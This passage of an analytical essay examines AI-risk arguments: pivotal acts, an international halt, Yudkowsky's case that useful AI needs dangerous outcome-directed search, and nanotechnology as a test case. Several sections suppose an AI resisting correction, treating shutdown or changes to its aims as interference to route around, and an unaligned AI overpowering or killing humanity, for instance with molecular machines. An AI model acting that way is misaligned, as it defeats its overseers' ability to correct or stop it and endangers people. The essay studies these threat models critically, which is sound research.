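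Another critic called the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem (how to reduce the risk from AI) with a tidy one that is harder to solve (how to find a single decisive act). The critic compared AI to nuclear power, where a SWAT team landing in the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. But engineers mostly make plants safe by intervening in many places and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't spread.

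A defender of the term answered that advanced AI is too new for such general lessons to carry much weight, and that the tidy problem may look harder only because people can see its difficulties. Another participant saw some use in the term but doubted that every plan must be all-or-nothing. Many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

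The critics have not dealt with that last point. Carlsmith describes a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many agents each do something undramatic. This is a good reason not to test every candidate on its own, since striking evidence might persuade governments to accept monitoring, and monitoring might give defensive work time to take effect. But somebody still has to show that a particular combination would be enough. Carlsmith does not analyze his candidates in detail, Critch assumes that his is sufficient, and Christiano states his disagreements mostly without argument.

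### An international halt

The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares now urge is close to an exception Yudkowsky made in his 2022 list, though it seems to conflict with the list. He wrote that the world can't just decide not to build advanced AI, because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He also wrote that restraint by all the powerful developers would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

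*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out an example of such a halt. The agreement would stop dangerous AI advances while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. It depends on a coalition that includes the US and China, and on verification, because the parties don't trust each other. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. He cited arms control agreements as precedents but acknowledged that verifying compliance would be difficult, particularly when inspectors have to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

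None of this requires advanced AI, so by Yudkowsky's test the halt is something people could already do. That is a reason not to wait for AI, and it doesn't count against the halt. The main obstacle is political, and Christiano also regards not building powerful AI as a difficult policy problem. It needs the kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less to gain by cheating. Carlsmith is worried enough about this to place "a large burden of proof" on strategies that rely only on restraint and human labour.

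At the end of 2026, governments were still far from a halt. Some had held talks about AI risk and signed declarations, but no international agreement limited how large an AI anyone could train. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* reports that members of both houses of the US Congress have asked what legislation would help. It distinguishes bills that could pass more easily and serve as first steps from harder ones that would address the core of the problem. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses the fifty-page proposal for a wider audience and still presents it as an example of what governments could sign.

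A lasting halt would make premise 2 false but not premise 1, because the halt would itself be the task that ends the acute risk period. It would also remove the deadline that rules out slow candidates such as human enhancement. If the halt broke down, the period would begin again.

AI might then be needed to keep the halt in place. One commenter expects a moratorium that relies on today's enforcement tools to collapse before alignment research has caught up, and suggests that AI could provide better tools. Providing them would be much easier than burning all GPUs, because the AI would be helping governments that had already agreed to the halt and would not have to defeat unwilling developers.

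A reader of Critch's earlier essay described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic strategy needs some of both. Yudkowsky assumes very little political help when he estimates how powerful the AI must be. If the major governments cooperated, much weaker AI might be enough, and inspecting data centres would matter more than being able to overpower anyone.

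## The argument that hard tasks require outcome-directed search

Even with governments' help, an AI that ended the acute risk period would probably have to solve some problems that people can't. Premise 3 is the claim that the first AIs able to do this will use general outcome-directed search. In 2021 Yudkowsky defended it mostly with images and thought experiments, and he said more than once that he didn't know how to get the idea across. His defence, together with Soares's notes on it, comes to four steps:

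1. A plan that works in a complicated world has to cope with obstacles.
2. Coping with obstacles that nobody listed in advance means choosing actions by their results.
3. One general way of doing this solves many subproblems more cheaply than a separate trick for each, so training produces the general way first.
4. The general way also works on problems that nobody wanted the AI to solve.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* discusses a similar summary that Shah drafted. According to that summary, developers will build the simplest thing first, and the simplest way to get a high-impact plan is to forecast what might happen, think of the obstacles and search for ways around them. Yudkowsky objected to several other parts of the summary but not to this argument.

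### Obstacles and results

Soares gives the example of a plan for founding a company that brings its founder wealth and acclaim almost every time anyone carries it out. A fixed list of actions couldn't work that reliably, because competitors would react and circumstances would differ. The plan would need to include ways to detect such problems and correct for them.

A list of rules could do the correcting only if it were unmanageably long. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a mind might follow rules as naturally as it pursues outcomes, Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that even a simple goal can require very complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. People who don't trust a bureaucrat with a goal have to work out in advance what each situation will demand and write it down as a rule of the form "if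 you observe this, do that". An agent that models the world and searches for its own actions doesn't need those rules.

Ngo accepted this and said his original claim had been far too general. He still saw no reason why a high-level goal like obedience should be less natural than a goal about outcomes. The rulebook example shows why an AI would search for its actions, but leaves open whether that search would serve a goal like obedience or a goal about outcomes.

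The faulty time machine that produces paperclips is a version of Yudkowsky's *outcome pump*, an imagined machine that only selects for outcomes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the pump resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so if its owner specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads.

The idea goes back to an unpublished story by Yudkowsky about a time loop that had to be consistent with itself. The loop killed the people who built the time machine, because if they had lived they wouldn't have kept the loop open long enough. Yudkowsky had already thought about evolution and human intelligence as processes that find ways to reach outcomes, and he says this third example helped him understand the general idea.

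He doesn't think a superintelligence would be as powerful as the pump, which could win a fair lottery. But he thinks the comparison stops people from assuming that an AI will overlook things. If a person can see a way to get more paperclips, an AI that searches better than people do will find that way or a better one.

However, the thought experiment stipulates that the pump can select among all possible futures without using any resources, while a real AI has limited computing power and an imperfect picture of the world. The thought experiment gives no reason to think that the weakest useful AI will select that strongly, or across that much of the world.

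### The cat and the mouse

Ngo asked where in an animal the search takes place. He suggested that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, only recognises patterns. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal is made up of only a visual cortex. He calls the whole cat a baby consequentialist because it reliably catches the mouse from many different starting positions.

But Yudkowsky doesn't think a cat imagines several plans and picks the best. When it misses a mouse, learning adjusts little pieces all over its brain. On the next hunt those pieces supply stored responses, which earlier failures have shaped towards catching the mouse. Someone who inspected the brain neuron by neuron might find no search anywhere. People do search explicitly, and he thinks this is part of why "humans have spaceships and cats do not".

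The cat example is a problem for the second step of the argument. Like the cat, an AI might handle familiar obstacles with responses that training had already selected for their results. In a later conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky thought that GPT-2, an early language model, very probably didn't check possible paths to a preferred outcome, and that the training process that created it was more like a consequentialist.

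So if an AI copes with obstacles, something must have selected its actions by their results, but that could have happened before deployment. The AI needs to search for itself only when an obstacle is new and its developers can't let it fail many times first. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for tasks that people can attempt only once or twice than for tasks they can easily practise many times.

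### Plans that lase

Some plans fail because their steps interfere with one another. Yudkowsky compared effective thinking to a laser, in which all the photons point in the same direction. Soares adopted the comparison and said that a plan *lases* if its actions reinforce one another and keep it on target. He thought that if a model like GPT-3 wrote a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that undermined one another.

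His smallest example of cross-purposes is a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges. Each round leaves the trader with one orange fewer. A trader who starts with 20 oranges has 4 after sixteen rounds, which is too few to trade again, even though nobody cheated and the trader agreed to every exchange.

No consistent exchange rate makes both trades worthwhile. Suppose the trader values each apple at *a* and each orange at *o*, however many of each they have. The first trade is a gain only if 2*a* > 5*o*, and the second only if 4*o* > 2*a*. Together these imply 4*o* > 5*o*, which is impossible if oranges are worth anything. A trader who valued an apple at three oranges would make the first trade and keep the apples, while one who valued it at one orange would refuse the first trade and keep the oranges.

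Arbital's *Coherence theorems* calls a plan like the orange trader's a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy would do strictly better. It quotes Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses it to argue that such circular preferences are irrational. An agent with foresight can avoid the standard money pump, but the book includes versions that exploit even these agents.

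Yudkowsky draws the larger conclusion that we should expect an advanced AI to resemble the ideal agent of expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its value to the agent and its estimated probability. He set out to explain why in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He told Ngo that training penalises losing trades and other wasted effort, and that as the waste disappears, the AI looks more and more like an imperfect copy of the ideal agent.

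Critics doubt that the mathematics proves that much. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the common claim that any system must either act like an expected utility maximizer or waste resources. One possible exception is an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose a trader has no view on whether two apples are better or worse than four oranges, or than five. They might trade five oranges for two apples, then the apples for four oranges, and end up one orange short. They could prevent this loss by refusing anything worse than what they have already given up, without setting an exchange rate between apples and oranges. *Why not subagents* argues that agents with such gaps will tend to make commitments that close them. A reply objects that this argument assumes one short-sighted rule for deciding which trades to refuse.

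Premise 3 doesn't depend much on how that dispute is resolved. Even if the theorems hold, they concern whether choices are consistent with one another, and a chess engine's moves can be. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training AI models to satisfy axioms of this kind, and points out that developers could do so without specifying what the models should value. Its February draft says that the resulting beliefs and values "could be terrible", so developers would still need other training signals. The fruit example gives good reason to expect that an effective plan won't undermine itself, but it doesn't show how much of the world the plan takes into account.

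Soares also applies the laser analogy to human intervention. A plan that reaches a distant target has to correct for interference, much as a laser would have to refocus in fog and change course when it meets mirrors. He compares people shutting down the AI to something that scatters the beam, and people changing its aims to mirrors. People want the plan to correct for every kind of interference except their own, which he calls a very unnatural thing to ask for. Shah thought this treated deference to people as a constraint imposed on a goal from outside, when it could be part of the goal itself.

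### Why training might find the general method first

Yudkowsky expects an AI that can search to solve hard problems using patterns that overlap and work together, though it might still rely on thousands of narrow tricks. He argues that hard problems contain many subproblems and that such patterns can help with all of them. He thinks most ways of searching for a solution will "stumble across something like that" before they find a separate answer to each subproblem.

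He used the video game Minecraft to explain to Alexander how training could produce this kind of unity. If developers reward an AI for achievements in the game, any part of the AI that works against those achievements lowers its score, and training can weaken that part. After enough training, the AI would play better than any person. But he added that a superintelligence watching it would still see "all kinds of crazy stuff" where human spectators saw only clever play.

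That remark supports Ngo's objection that early AIs might outperform people while still being far from ideal consequentialists. People are far from the ideal too, and they vary with the culture they grow up in. Ngo hoped developers could push an AI's departures from the ideal in useful directions. Yudkowsky replied that such departures begin to fade at the level of the greatest scientists, and that a pivotal act needs someone noticeably better than a human at engineering nanosystems. But by his own account of Minecraft, an AI can be superhuman at a task and still be far from ideal.

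Ngo has no way to ensure that an AI departs from outcome-directed search in the places that matter for safety. An AI that departs from it in random places may be no safer. Yudkowsky said that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

The main evidence that general ability arises easily comes from evolution. Natural selection favored skills like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals. It never favored building nuclear power plants, but the same genes turned out to be enough for that too. Yudkowsky made the same point by saying that the brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex".

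Ngo thought evolution had a special reason to favour general learning. The genome can carry so little information that people inherit almost none of their parents' knowledge and have to learn it again. Yudkowsky later gave Alexander a rough estimate of 7.5 megabytes for the instructions that wire the brain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he assumed that 90% of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain.

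A store that small has no room for a separate trick for every task, but a large neural network does. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the bottleneck was a valid reason why people are general, and he expected an AI trained without one to generalise more slowly, at least on theorem-proving. The third step is therefore considerably weaker for neural networks than for brains. Training may still favour a general method when no stored trick fits, but less strongly.

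### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky uses an analogy of red and blue cars to describe what happens after training has found a general method. He thinks that if an AI has learned to drive red cars, developers could at most train it to refuse to drive blue ones. The danger is that something inside the AI might one day use its skill to drive a blue car.

The analogy is persuasive because paint makes no difference to driving, but designing a molecular machine and manipulating a person are less obviously the same skill. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what theorem-proving draws on will overestimate how separate it is from other abilities. In his view, human mathematicians reuse the reasoning their ancestors used to make handaxes and deal with each other.

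Ngo suggested that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, so that they lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. If the bias can go either way, it gives no reason to assume that two unfamiliar skills are closely related, and people have to examine the skills themselves to find out.

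Yudkowsky had argued that good behaviour learned in safe situations might not carry over to dangerous ones, because the situations differ so much. Shah returned to the car example, pointing out that Yudkowsky wouldn't accept the same reasoning about cars of a new colour. Yudkowsky answered that he expects the AI's ability to carry over but its willingness to accept correction to fail. That claim needs a separate argument, because the car example only illustrates how abilities carry over.

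### A ladder of scientific tasks

Ngo and Yudkowsky also compared kinds of scientific work by the thinking they involve. Formal proof is the safest, since it need not refer to the world at all. Above it come four kinds of work, each of which adds something:

- **Analysing fixed data.** The AI studies observations that it had no part in producing, such as the results of a particle collider that others built and ran. Yudkowsky called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".
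- **Forming hypotheses about the world.** The AI has to work out what caused the observations, so it is now modelling the real world.
- **Designing experiments.** It must find a setup whose results would tell rival hypotheses apart. This is planning, because the AI chooses what to do by what would follow.
- **Engineering in the open world.** The AI has to make something work in conditions that nobody can simulate cheaply in full detail. Yudkowsky's test case is to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, and put them on a plate. He expects the first AI that can do it to be able to end the world.

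Yudkowsky agreed that an AI confined to old collider data would lack an important part of what makes science dangerous, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act for which such an AI would be enough.

Ngo doubted that the kinds of work were so distinct. He thought modelling the world was a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people moving around in bodies. Reasoning about one's effects on the world was also a matter of degree, and good science seemed to need much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than having the means at all. He said people in the 16th century could no more have supplied one mRNA vaccine than a hundred million.

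That is a fair point about knowledge, since a partial understanding of vaccines doesn't produce a vaccine, but it is weaker for planning. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments that last hours or days. It would reason very well about its data, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. An AI that can plan a two-day experiment may therefore be unable to run a secret campaign for a year.

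Yudkowsky liked limits of this kind as one precaution among several, but he didn't trust them. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had been trained on passages of about 380 tokens (small pieces of text) and then handled about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. The bigger problem for Ngo's proposal is that long tasks are commercially valuable. By 2026 developers had built software agents that could work for days, so they were training the ability he hoped they would leave out.

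The ladder also ranks tasks by how people would do them, which may be a poor guide to what an AI needs. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky admitted that it is very hard to tell what level of ability a problem will require. In 2014 he hadn't predicted that computers would master the board game Go by 2016, although its rules are simple and fully known. Some tasks high on the ladder might likewise be solved by a system that does less general thinking than a person would.

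### What "by default" means

Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected Ngo's summaries for making his claims too absolute. Ngo wrote that the AI's search process "is so general", and Yudkowsky changed this to "is by default so general". Ngo also had him saying that no training method would stop an AI from thinking about manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the methods people would come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world.

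He thinks far more is possible in principle. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. He compared the missing ideas to ReLUs, a simple component that makes neural networks work much better but took researchers decades to adopt. An equally simple way to build a capable AI without dangerous search may exist, but he doesn't know it and doubts that anyone will find it in time.

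This makes premise 3 a prediction about which abilities appear first, and ordinary training could prove it wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that training might build up enough shallow patterns to produce an AI that could engineer nanosystems but had never learned to understand people. He counted this among the more plausible "miracles" that could be named in advance. He put the chance that any miracle would save humanity at under 10%, largely because people seem unprepared to take advantage of one.

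Yudkowsky was also less certain about the timing than his tone suggests. Shah expects an AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually into planning, while Soares expected a "phase shift". Soares said Yudkowsky seemed confident that humanity wouldn't spend long with intermediate AIs that were useful but not yet frightening. Yudkowsky answered that such a period was "allowed" and that he would have no right to complain if it happened. His opponents are counting on that period. His view is a default expectation that may turn out wrong, so it supports a high probability that useful AIs will be dangerous, but not his flat statement in 2022 that there are no weak pivotal acts.

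### The evidence

Ngo complained that Yudkowsky deferred too much to the abstraction of consequentialism, and he saw a precedent in Yudkowsky's early focus on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses its new ability to do so again. Researchers then made rapid progress by training neural networks with far more computing power, and no AI had to improve itself. Ngo thought consequentialism might prove just as irrelevant in the years before AI becomes dangerous.

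Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed something but not that the abstraction had failed. He said that self-improvement would still matter once an AI was smart enough, but that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that the old argument relied on the unstated assumption that nothing else would make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. The argument for premise 3 relies on the same assumption. Its description of a very strong planner could be correct even if some less tidy kind of AI does the useful work first.

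Ngo then asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky's examples included that people want some things more than others, and that people who want money look for ways around a regulation that stops them making it. Ngo found these predictions too easy. A surprising one would have helped him tell whether consequentialism was a precise concept or only an evocative metaphor.

In the public discussion afterwards, which Shah and Yudkowsky had in front of them, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was asking for the wrong thing. He said that nobody expects calculus to predict a planet, and that the proper question is how anyone knows that a particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction. That seems right, and the examples of the fruit trades and the outcome pump can't show whether a neural network resembles it.

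Yudkowsky's direct evidence is natural selection and human beings, which he called the only two major datapoints about general optimization. He thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence than anything in economics, because creatures that evolved to run around the savanna also went to the Moon. This does show that a general ability can extend far beyond the tasks that produced it. But the two datapoints are not independent, since natural selection produced human beings. It also did so through a bottleneck that neural networks don't share.

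Yudkowsky and Ngo each found support for their views in the AI systems of 2021. GPT-3 could do many things that nobody had separately trained it to do, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that skills overlap more than his earlier opponents had expected. Ngo pointed out that it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed this to memorised shallow patterns, and neither he nor Soares expected such patterns to be enough to save or destroy the world. Soares admitted that these patterns had already taken AI further than he expected.

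## Designing molecular machines as a test case

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about a particular hard task, designing machines at molecular scale. It is Yudkowsky's usual example, and he thought the answer to one question about it might change his mind.

### What the machines would be

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, building an object piece by piece. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler worked through the physics of molecular-scale bearings, gears, motors and computers, then described a factory made of them.

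Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review for a charitable funder, describes the mature form of this technology as a "nanofactory" that could fit on a desk. It would build objects from simple molecules of common elements, following data files as a 3D printer does. Drexler estimated that it could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and he thought such systems could double their own equipment in the same time. At that rate, one factory would become about 400 in a day if there were enough energy and raw materials.

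Whoever controlled such factories would have enormous power. Open Philanthropy's review warns that they would make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly from a very small industrial base. Drexler gave a similar warning in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

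Yet the design work looks like pure physics and chemistry, with no politics or persuasion in it. That combination of power and apparently technical work made nanotechnology the standard example. If a narrow AI could do any task powerful enough to end the acute risk period, designing molecular machines seems a good candidate.

Nanotechnology is both the job Yudkowsky would give an aligned AI, as in "burn all GPUs", and the way he imagines an unaligned AI killing everyone. Doubts about nanotechnology can therefore change estimates of both how capable an AI must be to be useful and how capable it must be to be dangerous, though not always by the same amount.

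### Predicting a shape and designing a factory

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had recently built when the two men talked, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Ngo asked what the main differences were between predicting protein shapes and designing nanotechnology that could, say, assemble itself into a computer.

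Yudkowsky said it seemed "potentially cruxy" to him whether designing proteins that build factories that build the final machines posed a challenge different in kind from protein folding. If not, he told Ngo, "we could maybe just safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", an imaginary successor that would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He thought the two problems were different, and that anyone with a specific explanation of why nobody has built such machines yet would see that they take other kinds of thinking.

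The two men didn't list the differences, but several are clear. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Nobody has built a molecular factory, so an AI would have no finished designs to learn from and would have to rely on related chemistry and on simulations, which are only approximate.

A factory design is also much harder to score than a predicted protein shape. During training, a program can immediately calculate the error between AlphaFold's predicted shape and the measured one. A factory has to be fast, accurate and durable, and nobody can measure those things until it exists. Engineers could score each part separately, for stiffness or stability, but someone must first decide which parts the factory needs and how good each must be.

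A molecular factory would also have many parts that have to work together. Drexler told Smalley that the hard questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", and listed control, transport, error rates and the failure of components. A change to one part of the factory can stop another from working. Designing such a system doesn't necessarily take general intelligence, though. Chip designers can already use software to lay out billions of transistors because most of the pattern repeats, and Drexler describes automating molecular design in a similar way, with compilers and standard arrays of parts.

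AlphaFold didn't need to run experiments, because other people had already done them. The designer of a factory would face effects that no database covers and would have to choose experiments that could reveal them, which Yudkowsky counts as planning.

Understanding people matters least to either task. Neither protein folding nor the physics of a molecular gearbox requires it. It is relevant only to peripheral parts of the work, when the AI has to explain a procedure to laboratory staff or needs to know what the finished machines are for.

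So Yudkowsky seems right that designing a molecular factory is a different kind of task from predicting how a protein folds. But the differences are in planning and experiment, and they don't show that the AI would need strategic awareness, because it might be very good at planning how to use molecules and instruments without ever thinking about its operators.

Ngo proposed judging how likely that is by comparing the extra reward the AI gets in training from starting to model people with the extra reward from getting better at nanoengineering. If modelling people adds almost no reward, training is unlikely to produce it. Yudkowsky replied with his example of human evolution, which never rewarded anyone for building nuclear power plants. But by his own account, evolution did reward outwitting other people, among other things. Human history is therefore evidence that minds shaped partly by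 social competition can learn engineering, but it is much weaker evidence that a mind trained only on engineering would learn to manipulate people.

### Building nanosystems as a beaver builds dams

Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent AI could build nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities without any general ability to learn new subjects. Such an AI would be passively safe in at least some respects.

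He was doubtful, partly because animals lack so many abilities that would help them. Iron claws would be useful to many species, but no animal has evolved to look for ore, make charcoal and smelt iron in a clay furnace. Humans do this and many other things with one general ability. If specialised abilities could easily achieve such things, he would expect to see more examples in nature.

He then pointed out a weakness in this argument himself. No animal plays chess, but computers play it extremely well because chips are faster than neurons and calculate exactly. Ngo added that some things that are easy for engineers, such as spinning wheels, are hard for evolution to produce, so animals with a little human help might have ended up somewhere very different. The same could be true of a narrow AI.

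When asked whether such an AI was possible, Yudkowsky answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". Developers would have to prevent its engineering skill from extending to people, a problem similar to the one in his example of red and blue cars. He saw several subproblems that he didn't know how to solve, and he thought a more general AI would be the easier way to get nanotechnology.

He called an AI like this a "miracle", and counted it among the more plausible ones. It would understand its assigned goal but never learn enough to grasp "the big picture containing humans". He didn't expect this to happen, because his model of intelligence predicted otherwise. He also thought people whose model predicts disaster shouldn't start believing in one particular escape.

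AlphaFold 2 is a reason to think that a narrow AI is more likely to be able to design molecular machines than Yudkowsky thought. He recalled that in 2008 some people doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding as a step towards nanotechnology. He was confident that it could, but he admitted that he couldn't have predicted that an AI would do it by 2021 while still far less general than a human. Nanoengineering could also turn out to require less general intelligence than expected, although it lacks the large store of solved examples that made AlphaFold possible.

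### What AI designs now

DeepMind released a real AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, so it handles several interacting parts, but it doesn't decide what to build.

Other specialised programs do part of that job. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. It adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold 2 predicts that the protein will bind. In laboratory tests, between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target. MatterGen, from Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes crystals with requested properties. The team made one of these crystals in 2025, and its measured property was within 20% of the requested value.

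Neither program needs a general agent to direct it. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* the same year, language-model agents did much of the directing. One agent led a team of others with different scientific specialities, and a human researcher gave high-level feedback. The agents built a design process around existing protein programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and used it to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. In laboratory tests, two showed improved binding to recent variants of the COVID virus.

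The agents planned the work, the specialised programs predicted and scored the molecules, and people ran the experiments. Assigning a percentage to each contribution would be artificial. BindCraft and MatterGen worked without agents because their users had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

These results support Ngo on the molecular part of the work, where programs that were not trained on information about people already design working molecules. They also lend some support to Yudkowsky's "not by default". When researchers wanted an AI to choose methods and coordinate a project, they used language models, which learn a great deal about people from their training text. Such models were available and convenient, and nobody had to show that the planning required them. The molecular results are also limited, because a protein that binds to one target is a single component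 and still very far from a factory.

### Whether the machines are possible

Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought Drexler's machines could never work. He first argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules.

Smalley then argued that steering a reaction precisely takes something like an enzyme. He added that the enzymes we know work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would hold molecules in the right position and use only reactions that work reliably under those conditions. Smalley suspected that such reactions would make "a very, very short list".

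Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has done experiments of this kind, thought Smalley got important parts of the proposal wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called some of the objections flawed but others important. Open Philanthropy reports that in a 2006 review, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but didn't consider them a reliable guide to the speeds and error rates real machines would reach. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) described the technology as still in its early stages, with a literature dominated by older, speculative papers.

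There are few experimental results. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build with diamond-like materials and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all its members were theorists. In one of their simulations, a tool was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but in four runs out of five it pulled them off again. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time.

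Nobody could find out which simulation was right. Moriarty's group was the only experimental team on the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the researchers couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, which was an achievement but not a step towards a factory.

If these machines are physically impossible, no amount of intelligence will produce them, and the example can't show how capable a useful AI must be. Yudkowsky would need another act to make his case. An unaligned AI would also have one less way to overpower people, which might raise the danger threshold. If the machines are possible but Smalley was right about the short list, working designs will be rare, and finding one will take a stronger search.

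Starting with soft machines made of proteins or DNA, which work in water, would bring the task closer to what AlphaFold does. Drexler favours this route and would use the soft machines to build stiffer ones. titotal also finds DNA-based nanotechnology the most promising area, since living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves. Today's protein models would already cover more of the work if soft machines were enough for the job. But if the job needs dry, stiff ones, somebody has to work out how to get there from soft machines, and the physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how to do that.

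### The pace of the laboratory

titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, Drexler's factories are at least 60 years away, if they ever arrive. Drexler and a colleague were far more optimistic in 2015, telling Open Philanthropy that a well-funded and coordinated effort might produce a transformative version within a decade. Yudkowsky's deadline for a pivotal act was between three months and two years. Doing 60 years of work in two would mean going 30 times faster.

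titotal doubts that AI could speed things up that much. Accurate simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. People have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and much of the work consists of finding out why the last experiment failed. An AI can play thousands of games of Go in the time it takes a technician to clean a sample. One reader replied that even a human-level AI could apply almost unlimited labour to the theory, and another that a patient AI could wait months for a result.

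The need for experiments can raise or lower the amount of thinking the AI must do, depending on the schedule. With decades available, people could choose the experiments themselves and use narrow models for the calculations, much as BindCraft's users do. With only a year, the AI would have to get nearly everything right from theory, or else plan a long series of experiments and recover from unforeseen failures. Yudkowsky has made the related point that developers can't practically let an AI fail to build nanotechnology a million times during training. It would have to practise on tasks that are easier to repeat and then apply what it learned to a much harder problem.

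His conclusion that nanoengineering needs a dangerous AI therefore depends heavily on his deadline. Slow experiments would also give people many chances to inspect the work and stop it, but only if the AI had to use their laboratories.

### Doing without nanotechnology

Several of titotal's readers thought the review missed the point, because an unaligned AI could destroy humanity by other means. One of them partly disagreed, arguing that if someone keeps predicting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, people should become at least slightly less confident that it will sink. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example.

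The first reader has the stronger argument, though the change in confidence should be small. Yudkowsky presumably picked nanotechnology because it seemed an especially clear case, so losing it would weaken his argument somewhat. But if other routes to catastrophe are just as easy, the danger threshold stays where it was. The useful task, meanwhile, would be harder or impossible, which would be worse for anyone hoping to use nanotechnology safely.

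The useful task might not need nanotechnology either. Helping governments verify a halt could take far less engineering ability, but some alternatives to nanotechnology involve people much more directly. An AI that had to persuade reluctant governments to accept inspections would need an understanding of people that a beaver-like nanoengineer could do without.

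## Human scientists as evidence

Human researchers have split the atom, found the structure of DNA and invented the computer, and almost none of them have tried to take over the world. This suggests that research ability doesn't make a mind dangerously agentic. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects this argument but has a fictional optimist make it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The optimist points out that almost no mind anyone has met, human or AI, is ruthless, and asks why future minds should be different.

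Human scientists are evidence against premise 4, the claim that general outcome-directed search is dangerous unless someone has aligned it. They are not evidence against premise 3, the claim that the first sufficiently useful AIs will use such search, because a scientist who plans a ten-year research project is searching over real events and usually has a fair idea of how power works.

### Motive and means

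Scientists might refrain from trying to take over the world because they don't want to or because they couldn't succeed. If they don't want to, thinking well doesn't produce that desire, and an AI might do excellent research without it. Their record is much less reassuring if they lack only the means, because an AI may have means that no person has.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that expected an apocalypse, recruited trained scientists and tried to make weapons of mass destruction. Its anthrax infected nobody, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. So a few people with scientific training do acquire the motive for mass killing, but a lack of means has limited the damage.

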